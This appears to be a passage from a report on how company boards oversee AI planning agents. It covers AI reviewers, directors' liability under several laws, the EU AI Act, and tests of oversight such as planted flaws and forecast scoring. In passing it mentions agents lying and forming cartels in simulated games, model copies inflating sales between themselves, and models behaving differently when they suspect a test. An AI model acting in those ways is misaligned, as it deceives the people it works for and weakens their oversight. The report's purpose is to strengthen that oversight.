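Boards would most like help with a harder question: which of two reasonable plans is better. An AI model can score plans, as the graders in the consultancy scenarios did, but its scores need careful checking. Earlier research had found that an AI judge's scores can depend on the wording of its instructions, the length of the text and which model does the judging, so Shen and colleagues tested their rubrics for these effects and revised them. The graders also tended to let ethics affect their judgment of a proposal's business value, so Shen and colleagues added a separate ethics score to the business rubric and then ignored that score.

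Even a consistent score doesn't show that the grader can recognise a good strategy. The clients were simulated, so nobody carried out the proposals to see which made money. A board has the same difficulty when an AI reviewer ranks two warehouse plans.

A weak judge can still be of some use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a director picks the better of two plans 75% of the time, an AI reviewer does so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, the director is right in

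(0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40) = 82%

of cases. When they disagree, the director is right in 67%. The director should therefore never switch plans just because the AI reviewer prefers the other one, but a disagreement is a good reason to look again. This only works if the director chooses first. If the director has already read the AI reviewer's verdict, their agreement may mean very little.

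### Shared blind spots

An organisation can run ten copies of a reviewer almost as easily as one, and ten approvals look reassuring. How much they are worth depends on whether the copies miss the same things. Suppose that no copy of a model can see a share *s* of the flaws in a plan, and that each copy misses any other flaw with probability *m*. Then *n* copies together miss

s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

of the flaws. Adding copies shrinks the second term but leaves *s* as it was. In this invented example, *s* is 10% and *m* is 11%, so a single copy misses 20% of flaws:

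| Reviewers | Flaws that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One copy | 20% |
| Two copies | 11% |
| Ten copies | 10% |
| One copy and an unrelated reviewer who misses 40% | 8% |

Although the unrelated reviewer is twice as likely as a copy to miss a flaw, adding it helps more than adding nine further copies. That reviewer could be a person. Human approvers make many mistakes, as the experiments on deference show, but they are useful alongside an AI reviewer to the extent that their mistakes differ from the AI's.

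Nobody knows *s* for strategic plans, but there are signs that it isn't small. *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* observes that agents in a group tend to act alike in the same situation, so if one makes a bad choice, the others generally do too. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. After the accounting rules changed in the simulated coffee trade, the only inflated sales that remained were between two copies of GPT-6 Astra.

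#### What makes a reviewer independent

Using a model from another developer as the reviewer is the simplest step and probably worthwhile. It is unlikely to remove every shared blind spot, because developers train their models on much of the same text and all want them to be helpful.

The manufacturer's AI reviewer should also get the sales records, suppliers' quotes and draft contracts directly from the company's systems. If it reads only the planning agent's summary, it can check whether the summary makes sense but not whether it is true. It should estimate the main figures itself before it sees the planning agent's estimates, for the same reason that directors should write down their views first.

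The reviewer's instructions matter as well. Cash was supposed to restrain Claudius, but it was also trying to reach $15,000 in revenue for the quarter. A reviewer told to get a good warehouse programme approved will tend to help the planner improve the proposal. It would be better to ask it for the most likely reasons the programme would fail, and to judge it on whether those reasons are sound, regardless of whether the board approves the plan.

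Finally, the planning agent should have no power over the reviewer. It should not choose the reviewer, write its instructions, edit its report or decide whether the report reaches the board. The two agents also should not settle their disagreements in private, because those disagreements are some of the most useful information a board can get.

### Which parts of a review to give to AI

AI reviewers are most useful for problems that a person can confirm quickly once someone has pointed them out. The manufacturer might use one for these checks:

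| Check | What the AI reviewer might find | How a person confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The yearly savings add up to $5.1 million, not $6.1 million | Redo the sum |
| Consistency | The forecast assumes 500 orders an hour, but the staffing plan assumes 430 | Compare the two pages |
| Missing evidence | The repair budget relies on a breakdown rate with no source | Ask the supplier for its records |
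| Legal requirements | The plan omits a permit that the new site may need | Ask a lawyer |

The argument for this division is based more on reasoning than on trials of strategic reviews, though the success of Claudius's price checks supports it. If the AI reviewer is wrong about the savings, someone loses a few minutes, but if it is wrong that robots are better than a second shift, the company may need two years to find out. Legal checks fall in between, because a lawyer may need days to confirm a finding, which is still much quicker than waiting for a regulator to object.

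A report that lists no problems is less useful than one that does, because the plan may be sound or the reviewer may have missed something. The AI reviewer should therefore list what it checked and which documents it used. It should also rank its findings by how much they could change the decision. A board that receives 200 unranked findings, most of them minor, will soon stop reading and could overlook the missing $1 million if it is listed 140th.

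People should still decide whether the goal is right, how much risk to accept and which of two sound plans to choose. Those decisions depend partly on what the organisation values, and even where they don't, a board has little evidence for trusting an AI reviewer's preference. An AI reviewer can still help by working out which facts a decision depends on. For example, it might find that the robots beat a second shift only if the warehouse handles at least 460 orders an hour. The directors could then ask the operations manager, who knows what the warehouse is like in December, whether it handles that many.

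## Who is legally answerable for a strategy an AI agent chose?

Nobody can sue, fine or disqualify a planning agent or its AI reviewers, because an AI system is not a legal person. If a strategy goes wrong, the company that used the agent answers to outsiders, and its directors and managers may have to answer to the company, its shareholders or a regulator. The company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong advice about refunds from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

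Courts rarely hold directors liable just because a plan failed. They mostly look at how the directors reached their decision, so what the directors did before approving the agent's plan matters a great deal.

### What directors can hand over, and what they must keep

#### Delaware

Most of America's largest companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of the state's *General Corporation Law* requires a company's business to be managed by its board or under the board's direction, so directors can leave the daily work to others. They can also delegate most of their powers to a committee of directors, but a committee can't change the bylaws or approve anything the law requires shareholders to vote on, such as most mergers.

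Directors have full protection if they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. An AI agent fits awkwardly into that list, because the experts must be persons. Directors might argue that the agent's forecast is one of the company's records, but their argument would be stronger if an officer had checked and presented it. The manufacturer should therefore have its finance chief present the warehouse plan and vouch for the figures.

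Section 141 also limits how far ahead a director can approve something without a meeting. A director may sign a written consent that takes effect on a later event, but only if the event happens within 60 days, and may revoke the consent until it takes effect. The manufacturer's directors therefore can't sign consents in January for the agent to use when the pilot ends in July. They could approve the later stage conditionally at a meeting, though that would defeat much of the purpose of a review gate.

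In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the best-known case about approving a plan unread, Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent. They had agreed at a two-hour meeting to sell the company, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without studying the merger agreement. Because of their negligence, they lost the protection of the business judgment rule. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that under this rule, courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully.

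Approving an agent's 300-page plan unread would probably breach the same duty of care. However, Delaware changed its law after the case to let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, which includes knowingly ignoring a duty. It would probably protect directors who skipped one document in a busy month, but might not if they had decided never to read the agent's plans.

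#### The Caremark duty of oversight

Delaware directors also have a *Caremark* duty, named after a 1996 decision, to oversee the company. They must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, and must not consciously ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports that the court let the case proceed because a board that makes no effort to stay informed about a critical compliance issue may not be acting in good faith.

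Two rulings about Boeing show how much a board's reporting system can matter. After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, shareholders argued that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The court let their claim proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Boeing's board had by then created an aerospace safety committee, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026). Shareholders sued again after a door plug came off a Boeing jet in January 2024, and the court dismissed that claim in August 2026. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that reports of serious, recurring risks don't prove bad faith alone. Shareholders must show that directors consciously ignored warnings that clearly pointed to illegality or imminent damage to the company and that closely related to the harm. Directors therefore have little reason to avoid asking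 for reports of problems with an AI agent.

Caremark claims mainly concern illegal conduct and safety, and seldom plans that merely lose money. If the warehouse robots turn out to be a poor investment, a Caremark claim would almost certainly fail. It would have a better chance if the company's pricing agent had joined a cartel, as agents did in the vending-machine games, and the board had never arranged for anyone to check. Even then, shareholders would probably lose. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), Blue Bell's directors were very likely to win their trial, which ended in March, although their testimony raised doubts about how the company had monitored warnings. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI as of May.

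#### The United Kingdom

Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They may take advice and delegate work, but the decision has to be their own. Section 174 requires them to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. They must show the knowledge and skill reasonably expected of someone in their job, and also use any greater knowledge and skill they have. A director who used to run a robotics company would have to examine the warehouse plan more expertly than the other directors.

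The collapse of Barings, a London bank, is the leading example of delegation without supervision. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid losses that reached £827 million in 1995. He reported remarkable profits, and his superiors kept sending him money without finding out why he needed it. A court later disqualified three senior executives from serving as directors. The judge held that directors may delegate, but must still supervise the work and understand the business well enough to do so. The same reasoning would apply to a board that kept funding an AI agent because its reports looked good.

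A director who approved a plan without reading it would probably breach both sections. Unlike a Delaware company, a British company can't waive its directors' liability for negligence in advance, although a court can excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably.

#### Germany

A German public company has a management board and a supervisory board. Under section 76 of the Stock Corporation Act, the management board runs the company on its own responsibility. Lawyers generally take this to mean that its members can have others prepare a strategy but must make the basic decisions themselves. The company's articles or the supervisory board must also list kinds of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent, so German law already requires a form of reserved decision.

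Section 93 protects managers who could reasonably believe, on the basis of adequate information, that they were acting for the company's benefit. If the company sues them, they must prove that they met their duty. In its 2011 ISION decision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that managers who rely on legal advice must give all the facts to an independent, qualified adviser and then check whether the answer is plausible. If courts apply the same test to AI, managers who haven't read a plan will fail it, because they can't have checked its plausibility. An agent that assesses its own plan may also fail the requirement of independence.

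| | Delaware | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must keep | Direction of the business and oversight of serious risks | Independent judgment and supervision | The basic decisions about running the company |
| Approving a plan unread | Probably careless, but damages are unlikely without bad faith | Probably a breach | Probably a breach, and managers bear the burden of proof |
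| Who can be a director | Only natural persons (human beings) | Natural persons and companies, with at least one natural person | Only natural persons |

An AI system can't be a director under any of these laws. SKAI, which has a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, could not hold the same seat on a Delaware company's board. A British company might try to get round the rule by appointing a second company as a director and letting an AI agent run it. But if the second company is also British, it must have a human director, who would owe that company the same duties.

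### The EU AI Act

Company law mainly protects the company and its shareholders, while the European Union's AI Act is concerned with the people an AI system might harm. The Act regulates "providers", who develop AI systems or have them developed under their own name, and "deployers", who use them. A manufacturer that builds its own planning agent may be both.

Article 14 is mostly a duty on providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its context. The overseers must be able to:

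- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For strategy, the power to disregard the agent's advice before signing a contract is worth more than a stop button.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms.

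Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

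Most systems in use before those dates will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Agents may not stay exempt for long because their developers often replace the underlying models, though it's unclear which replacements would count as a significant change. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems haven't changed.

#### Three decisions tested against the list

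The Act's oversight duties depend on what a system is for, not on the size of the decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, describe Annex III as an exhaustive list. Under the guidelines, adding a human approver doesn't make a high-risk system low-risk, and an organisation can't avoid the duties by splitting the work among several agents if their combined output influences a listed kind of decision.

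**The $20 million for robots** falls outside the list, which doesn't cover dividing a budget or choosing warehouse machinery, whatever the amount. The main remaining duty is the mild one of supporting the AI literacy of staff who work with the system.

Using the agent for the staffing decisions that follow may well count as high-risk. Suppose the robots replace 40 workers and the agent ranks everyone by punctuality and performance ratings to suggest who should go. Under the draft guidelines, redundancy counts as termination of employment, which is a listed high-risk use. The guidelines also cover cases where a person formally decides but relies significantly on the AI's output, so the system is still high-risk if the manager simply signs the agent's list.

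A plan that only proposes 40 fewer posts, without assessing anyone, is harder to classify. The guidelines exclude minor day-to-day arrangements but include significant changes to regular working hours, so the second shift, the board's cheaper alternative to the robots, might be closer to a regulated use than the robots are. If the company bought a general planning agent and used it to select workers for dismissal, it could also take on the provider's duties under Article 25, because it would have given the system a new, high-risk purpose.

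An AI agent that decides which pumps a water company replaces over five years is high-risk only if the government has identified the company as a critical entity and the agent works as a "safety component", meaning it directly protects people or property from physical harm. An agent that looks for worn pumps whose failure could injure people might qualify. One that only spreads replacement costs over the five years would not, because the guidelines exclude tools for optimising cost and efficiency, and the July amendments narrow the definition in a similar way.

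This distinction is easier to draw for software that controls a valve than for software that chooses a strategy. An agent that postpones a pump's replacement to save money could contribute to an accident four years later, even though safety was never part of its job. A company that uses such an agent should apply the human-oversight rules voluntarily, especially since the guidelines are still a draft and wouldn't bind a court even once final.

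### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls, and help users behave responsibly. It covers any organisation that deploys agents, whatever the purpose, so it would apply to the warehouse plan that the AI Act leaves out.

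Under the framework, a human should approve the agent's actions at significant checkpoints. According to Bengio and colleagues, the triggers include high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions, as well as boundaries set by the user. The manufacturer could therefore add its own conditions, such as requiring approval for any contract longer than a year. In a case study, the authority also recommends placing a kill switch where the agent can't tamper with it.

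Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use AI to help with oversight.

Under the same principle, developers build the means for an agent to pause and ask for human input, and deployers decide when it must do so. If several organisations' agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should oversee the whole chain. For example, if the manufacturer's agent hands delivery planning to a haulage firm's agent, the manufacturer should still know who can stop each agent.

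This is sensible advice about who should do what, but it doesn't settle who is liable when something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage.

### Named managers in British finance

Financial regulators can assign responsibility more directly. Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably take. Managers who delegate must choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. This rule was written for human delegates, but a manager who gives work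 to an AI agent remains responsible for it.

A case at TSB, a British bank, shows how this can work for a strategic decision. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that the sister company was ready and able to run the platform.

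The case involved no AI agent, but a manager who accepts an agent's report that a new system is ready would be open to the same criticism. However, the regime covers only financial firms, and managers face this kind of personal liability only if the firm has broken a regulatory requirement. If a bank's agent chose a lawful strategy that lost money, the named manager might lose their job but would probably not face a fine.

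### Which texts bind

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Company law in Delaware, the UK and Germany | Binding | Directors of companies formed there |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems | Draft, and not binding when final | Companies and authorities interpreting the Act |
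| Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Binding | Senior managers at British financial firms |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 | Voluntary | Developers and deployers of agents |

Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. A British judge deciding what a reasonably diligent director would have done about an agent might look at what published guidance recommended at the time.

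### Blame without control

A human approver can be blamed for a decision they had little power to change. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming this person protects the technology and the company that runs it.

In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault for watching a phone instead of the road, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for weak safety management and for not dealing with people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works.

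Someone who approves a strategy has much more time than a safety driver, but may have just as little control. Suppose the manufacturer's operations manager is asked to approve a $900,000 contract. The agent chose the supplier months ago, the installation team is waiting, and the manager has an hour to decide and can't see the competing quotes. If the project fails, the records will show that the manager approved the contract, but probably not that refusing would have stopped the whole programme.

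Article 26 of the EU AI Act would help, because it requires the company using the AI to give its overseers authority and support. But it covers only high-risk systems and gives little guidance on what the overseers must do. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found the same lack of guidance in the draft of Article 14.

Before it makes anyone an approver, an organisation can reduce the problem by checking that the person has enough time, can see the original evidence, can refuse without someone else's permission, and will not be penalised for refusing. If any of these conditions is not met, the organisation should change the arrangement or give the decision to someone more senior. It can also limit each person's approval to what they have checked. A finance manager might sign for the cost estimates and a lawyer for the permits, while the board takes responsibility for the decision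 as a whole.

None of this should excuse directors. They can demand more time, more information or a different plan, so they usually have the control that a junior approver lacks. If they choose not to use that control, they can't fairly claim that the agent made the decision.

### Records of a considered decision

Good records show whether directors were careful, so they can be used to defend directors or to hold them liable. Debevoise draws this lesson from the Boeing ruling and advises boards to document their engagement with reported risks as it happens. Such records matter even more in Germany, where managers have to prove that they met their duty.

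For the warehouse plan, useful records would include:

- the documents the directors received, and how many days they had to read them
- the directors' own views, written before they saw the agent's recommendation
- the questions they asked, who answered them, and what they changed as a result
- any objections, including those that the majority rejected
- the version of the agent's model, its instructions and the data it used

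Changes to the plan are particularly good evidence that the board did more than sign it, for example if it cut the first stage from two sites to one after questioning the December forecast. But a board can examine a sound plan carefully and change nothing. In that case, the evidence has to come from the board's questions and the answers it received.

A polished explanation is weaker evidence, because most analysts in Anthropic's trial justified their choices by repeating the agent's arguments. The planning agent should therefore not write the minutes. Delaware law requires a company to assign an officer to record the board's meetings. That officer could use a different AI tool to draft the minutes, but should correct the draft from their own notes soon after the meeting.

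The company also needs to keep the records long enough. Article 26 requires it to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. A company that kept only six months of logs would have deleted the logs of the robot decision more than a year before it knew the result. Claims against directors can come later still. The usual time limit is about three years in Delaware, six in England and five in Germany, where it rises to ten if the company was listed on a stock exchange at the time of the breach.

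## How can an organisation test its oversight, and when can it loosen it?

An organisation that lets an agent make decisions will eventually want to know whether it can supervise the agent less. For strategic decisions, the agent's record will be too short to settle this for a long time. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has made 12 decisions, all with known results, and none has failed seriously. If the decisions are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹². The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound. For *n* decisions it is

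1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 decisions the bound is 22%, so the company can't rule out an agent that fails one time in five. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 decisions without a serious failure. If the agent makes one 18-month commitment every quarter, the 59th result will arrive 16 years after the first decision. Even at a 5% failure rate, an agent that makes 20 such decisions a year would have at least one serious failure in 64% of years.

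Shared causes weaken the record further. If the 12 decisions fall into four groups of three, and each group succeeds or fails together because it relies on one demand forecast, the company has only four independent results, and the bound rises to 53%. If the company switched models after the eighth decision, the bound for the current model is also 53%, because it has made only four decisions. The earlier results are still some evidence about the current model, because successive models have a lot in common. But in the vending-machine games, newer versions sometimes returned to lying that their predecessors had largely given up.

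A clean record also depends partly on the reviewers. Suppose they refused five of the agent's proposals while it built up 59 successes. Nobody knows how those five would have turned out, but if all five had failed, the agent acting alone would have failed in 5 of 64 cases, or about 8%. The organisation should therefore count refused proposals separately before using the record to justify removing the reviewers.

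### Planting flaws on purpose

A seeded-flaw test gives reviewers deliberately flawed proposals and counts how many they catch, which produces results in days rather than years. Pistillo and colleagues suggest two versions that AI companies could report to the US government. In one, testers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' work and measure the share that the AI monitors and the people both miss. In the other, they send flawed proposals to the people who authorise the most important decisions and measure how many those people override.

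Apollo Research has planted failures in real agents' records to test automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

Suppose the manufacturer plants 20 flaws over a year and its reviewers catch 16. Their estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Reviewers whose true detection rate is only 60% would catch 16 or more about one time in twenty. Catching 80 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 87%, but few organisations could prepare that many realistic flaws.

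The average can also hide a weakness. The reviewers might have caught all ten arithmetic errors but only six of ten bad assumptions, such as a demand forecast based on an unusually good year. Software could have found most of the arithmetic errors, so the reviewers' lower catch rate on assumptions is more worrying.

Reviewers can catch every flaw by rejecting every proposal, so the test needs sound proposals too. In the $12 million warehouse programme, a review gate adds 2.8*r* − 6.6*f* million dollars before accounting for delay, where *r* is the share of failing projects that reviewers stop and *f* is the share of good projects they stop. If the test results carry over to real projects, reviewers who catch 16 of 20 flawed proposals and wrongly reject 2 of 20 sound ones add about $1.6 million. Given the uncertainty in *r* alone, the value could be anywhere from $0.9 million to $2.0 million.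 But *f* could be anything from 1% to 32%, and that uncertainty alone gives a wider range, from $0.1 million to $2.2 million. For this programme, the company would therefore learn more by adding sound proposals to the test than by adding flawed ones.

A board that sees four plans a year can't be given 20 fake ones, so it could review altered versions of old proposals in a workshop, or the company could plant single flaws in real plans, such as leaving out a $4 million cancellation charge. Someone outside the review should keep a sealed list of the flaws and correct each one before anyone signs the plan. The company can do most of the testing with finance analysts and managers, who see many more of the agent's proposals. Zhu and Cai also want experiments to measure how supervision changes when people are tired or oversee several agents at once, so the company should plant some of the flaws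 during the busiest week of the year.

If AI reviewers read the plans first, the company should test the AI and human reviewers together. Suppose it plants 40 flaws in the plans. The AI reviewer flags 30, and people act on 24 of those warnings and dismiss the other six. People also find four of the ten flaws that the AI missed. That leaves 12 flaws, or 30%, that get through. Half of them get through because people dismissed a correct warning, and a better AI reviewer would not fix that.

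### What airports learned from planted weapons

Other industries have used such tests for years. American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests the officers who watch airport X-ray screens. Software adds fictional guns and explosives to the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, and officers who find less than a target percentage of them in a month must take extra training. Undercover testers also carry dangerous items through checkpoints, and an officer who misses one must stop doing that job until retrained.

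The TSA also adjusts the difficulty of its test images. It may replace an image that nearly everyone spots with a harder one, and check whether an image that nearly everyone misses is unrealistic. A company could do the same with its planted flaws, because a test that reviewers always pass provides little information.

The airport programme had data-reporting problems that a company could easily repeat. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results from the X-ray test to the national database. GAO (2016) attributes the gaps to incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading.

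A later audit, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), found a more serious problem with the undercover tests. Local airport staff and a team from headquarters ran the same scenarios, and in all three half-year periods that GAO examined, officers at passenger checkpoints did better when local staff ran the test. This was probably because the officers often knew they were being tested. At one airport the local test coordinator routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests, and at another an officer said the testers always used the same bag. A planning department that tests its own reviewers would probably get inflated results too, especially if every flawed proposal came from the same person in the same format.

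The TSA's inspection office took more care. It warned the airport's security director only just before testing began, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, before word could spread. It also decided in advance which results to exclude, and reported confidence intervals. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues caution that tests like these probably overstate detection in normal work, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

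A company should also base its planted flaws on the ways its plans could do the most damage, including the commitments that would be hardest to reverse. The TSA's own risk assessment for 2016 included 20 attack scenarios involving the fast lanes for pre-approved passengers. But its operations office, which relied mainly on professional judgement, included such a lane in only one of the 30 scenarios it planned for the following year.

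Organisations also don't always fix the weaknesses their tests find. The inspection office submitted nine vulnerabilities to a TSA process that began in 2015, and by September 2018 TSA had formally resolved none of them through that process. TSA sometimes took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. Before the manufacturer runs its first test, it should set a deadline for acting on the results and name the person who must do so.

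### Other figures that arrive early

The **override rate**, the share of an agent's proposals that people refuse or change, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If reviewers override 3 proposals out of 100, they may have caught all of 3 flawed proposals or only a fifth of 15. A seeded-flaw test helps to distinguish these cases. Provided the reviewers rarely reject sound proposals, catching 80% of planted flaws implies that about 3% ÷ 0.8, or just under 4%, of proposals are flawed. If they catch only 20%, the estimate rises to about 15%, and the reviewers are probably missing most of the flawed proposals.

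The **time from warning to action** shows whether the organisation can use what its reviewers find. Pistillo and colleagues divide it into the time from the agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. For example, a supplier to the warehouse project might miss a deadline on 3 March. The finance team reports it on 10 March, the board discusses it on 14 April, and the company suspends the contract on 2 May. By then 60 days have passed and, at $100,000 a week, the company has spent about $860,000. More than half of the delay came from waiting for a board meeting, so a rule for calling an urgent meeting would help more than a faster warning.

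A sudden rush of warnings can make this time much longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 warnings at a company whose staff review 50 a week. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly two years, although staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. A company with several planning agents could rehearse a recession that triggers reviews of all the agents' projects in the same month.

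**Total outstanding commitments** show how much the company could lose if the agent turns out to plan poorly. The payment software already adds them up to enforce the cumulative limits. At an AI company, much of the exposure is computing power, so Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion.

Finally, the organisation should record every **breach of a reserved decision**, including accidental ones, such as a careless promise in an email. Software that blocks risky actions stops only the kinds of action that someone has classified as risky, so a report of zero breaches is weak evidence that none occurred unless someone has also searched a sample of the agent's contracts and emails.

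### Scoring forecasts

An agent's plan rests on forecasts, and many of these come true or fail long before the plan does. If the agent attaches probabilities to them, the organisation can use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are four invented forecasts for the warehouse project:

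| Forecast | Agent | Manager | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers by 1 March | 90% | 70% | Yes |
| Training costs less than $200,000 | 90% | 60% | Yes |
| No safety stoppage before June | 95% | 80% | Yes |
| The pilot handles 450 orders an hour by May | 80% | 60% | No |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.16 | |

The agent was closer than the manager on the first three forecasts. But its 0.8 forecast for the pilot had a squared error of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, against 0.36 for the manager, and this cancelled the agent's lead.

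The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects a score of 0.21. If the same forecaster exaggerates to 90%, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. This is useful with agents because language models can overstate their confidence when that wins them work.

Four forecasts are far too few to choose between the agent and the manager, but four a week would make about 200 in a year. People should choose the questions, because an agent could otherwise improve its score by predicting things that are nearly certain. They should also prefer events that the agent can't bring about by wasting money, for example by paying for overtime to meet its own delivery date. Accurate short-term forecasts don't show that a two-year plan is good, but a planner who repeatedly gets the next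 month wrong is unlikely to be right about later years.

### Running the agent alongside human planners

Before giving an agent any authority, an organisation can have the agent and the human planners work separately on the same decision. Both receive the same information and deadline, and neither sees the other's plan until both have finished. The organisation then follows the human plan. The extra work is mostly running the agent and comparing the results, because the planners would have made their plan anyway.

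The main difficulty is that the company carries out only one plan. If it chooses the managers' plan for a second shift and that works well, nobody will find out whether the agent's plan to use robots would have worked better. The company can partly address this by asking both sides to forecast the results of whichever plan it chooses. The agent might predict that the second shift will cost $2.30 an order by September, and the managers might predict $2.05. Both forecasts are about the same plan, so the company can score them fairly.

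Where decisions are small and numerous, a company can go further and run a randomised trial. It might have the agent plan purchases for ten randomly chosen product lines while people plan the other ten, and compare the costs after six months. Such a trial gives the most convincing evidence available, but it isn't possible for one-off decisions, such as those about a manufacturer's only warehouse.

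Parallel running should continue until it has covered a period when something went wrong. Zhu and Cai recommend a similar progression for agents that control robots and laboratory equipment. They start with simulation, move to limited trials with expert supervision and stop conditions fixed in advance, and then deliberately introduce faults before letting the agent work unattended for longer. Testers could introduce similar faults for a planning agent by giving it a late sales report or two sets of figures that disagree. They could then see whether the agent notices the conflict and asks about it, which they couldn't learn from a quarter without problems.

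### Widening and narrowing the limits

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with narrow authority and gains more as evidence accumulates. Following Zhu and Cai's principle of "justified delegation", an organisation would widen an agent's authority only where evidence shows that the agent stays within it, that people can detect the agent's failures, and that the organisation can recover from them. By this standard, a very capable agent may deserve less authority than a simpler one if its work is harder to check. Zhu and Cai present the principle as a guide to judgement, without a scoring system.

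The manufacturer could turn it into rules like these, with invented thresholds:

| Evidence | Needed to widen a limit | Enough to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Results of similar decisions | No serious failure in 59, or one in 93 | Two serious failures in a year |
| Planted flaws that reviewers catch | At least 32 of 40 | Fewer than 24 of 40 |
| Forecasts | A better Brier score than the managers' over six months | A score worse than 0.25 |
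| Time from warning to action | Under 14 days | Over 30 days |
| Breaches of reserved decisions | None, after a search | Any |

The agent would have to meet every condition in the middle column to gain authority, but any one condition in the right-hand column would be enough to reduce it. The imbalance makes sense because overly tight limits mostly cause delay, while overly loose ones can let the agent make a commitment the company can't undo.

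Two of the rows measure the organisation rather than the agent. If reviewers miss most planted flaws, even an excellent agent shouldn't get more authority, because they would probably not notice if its decisions got worse.

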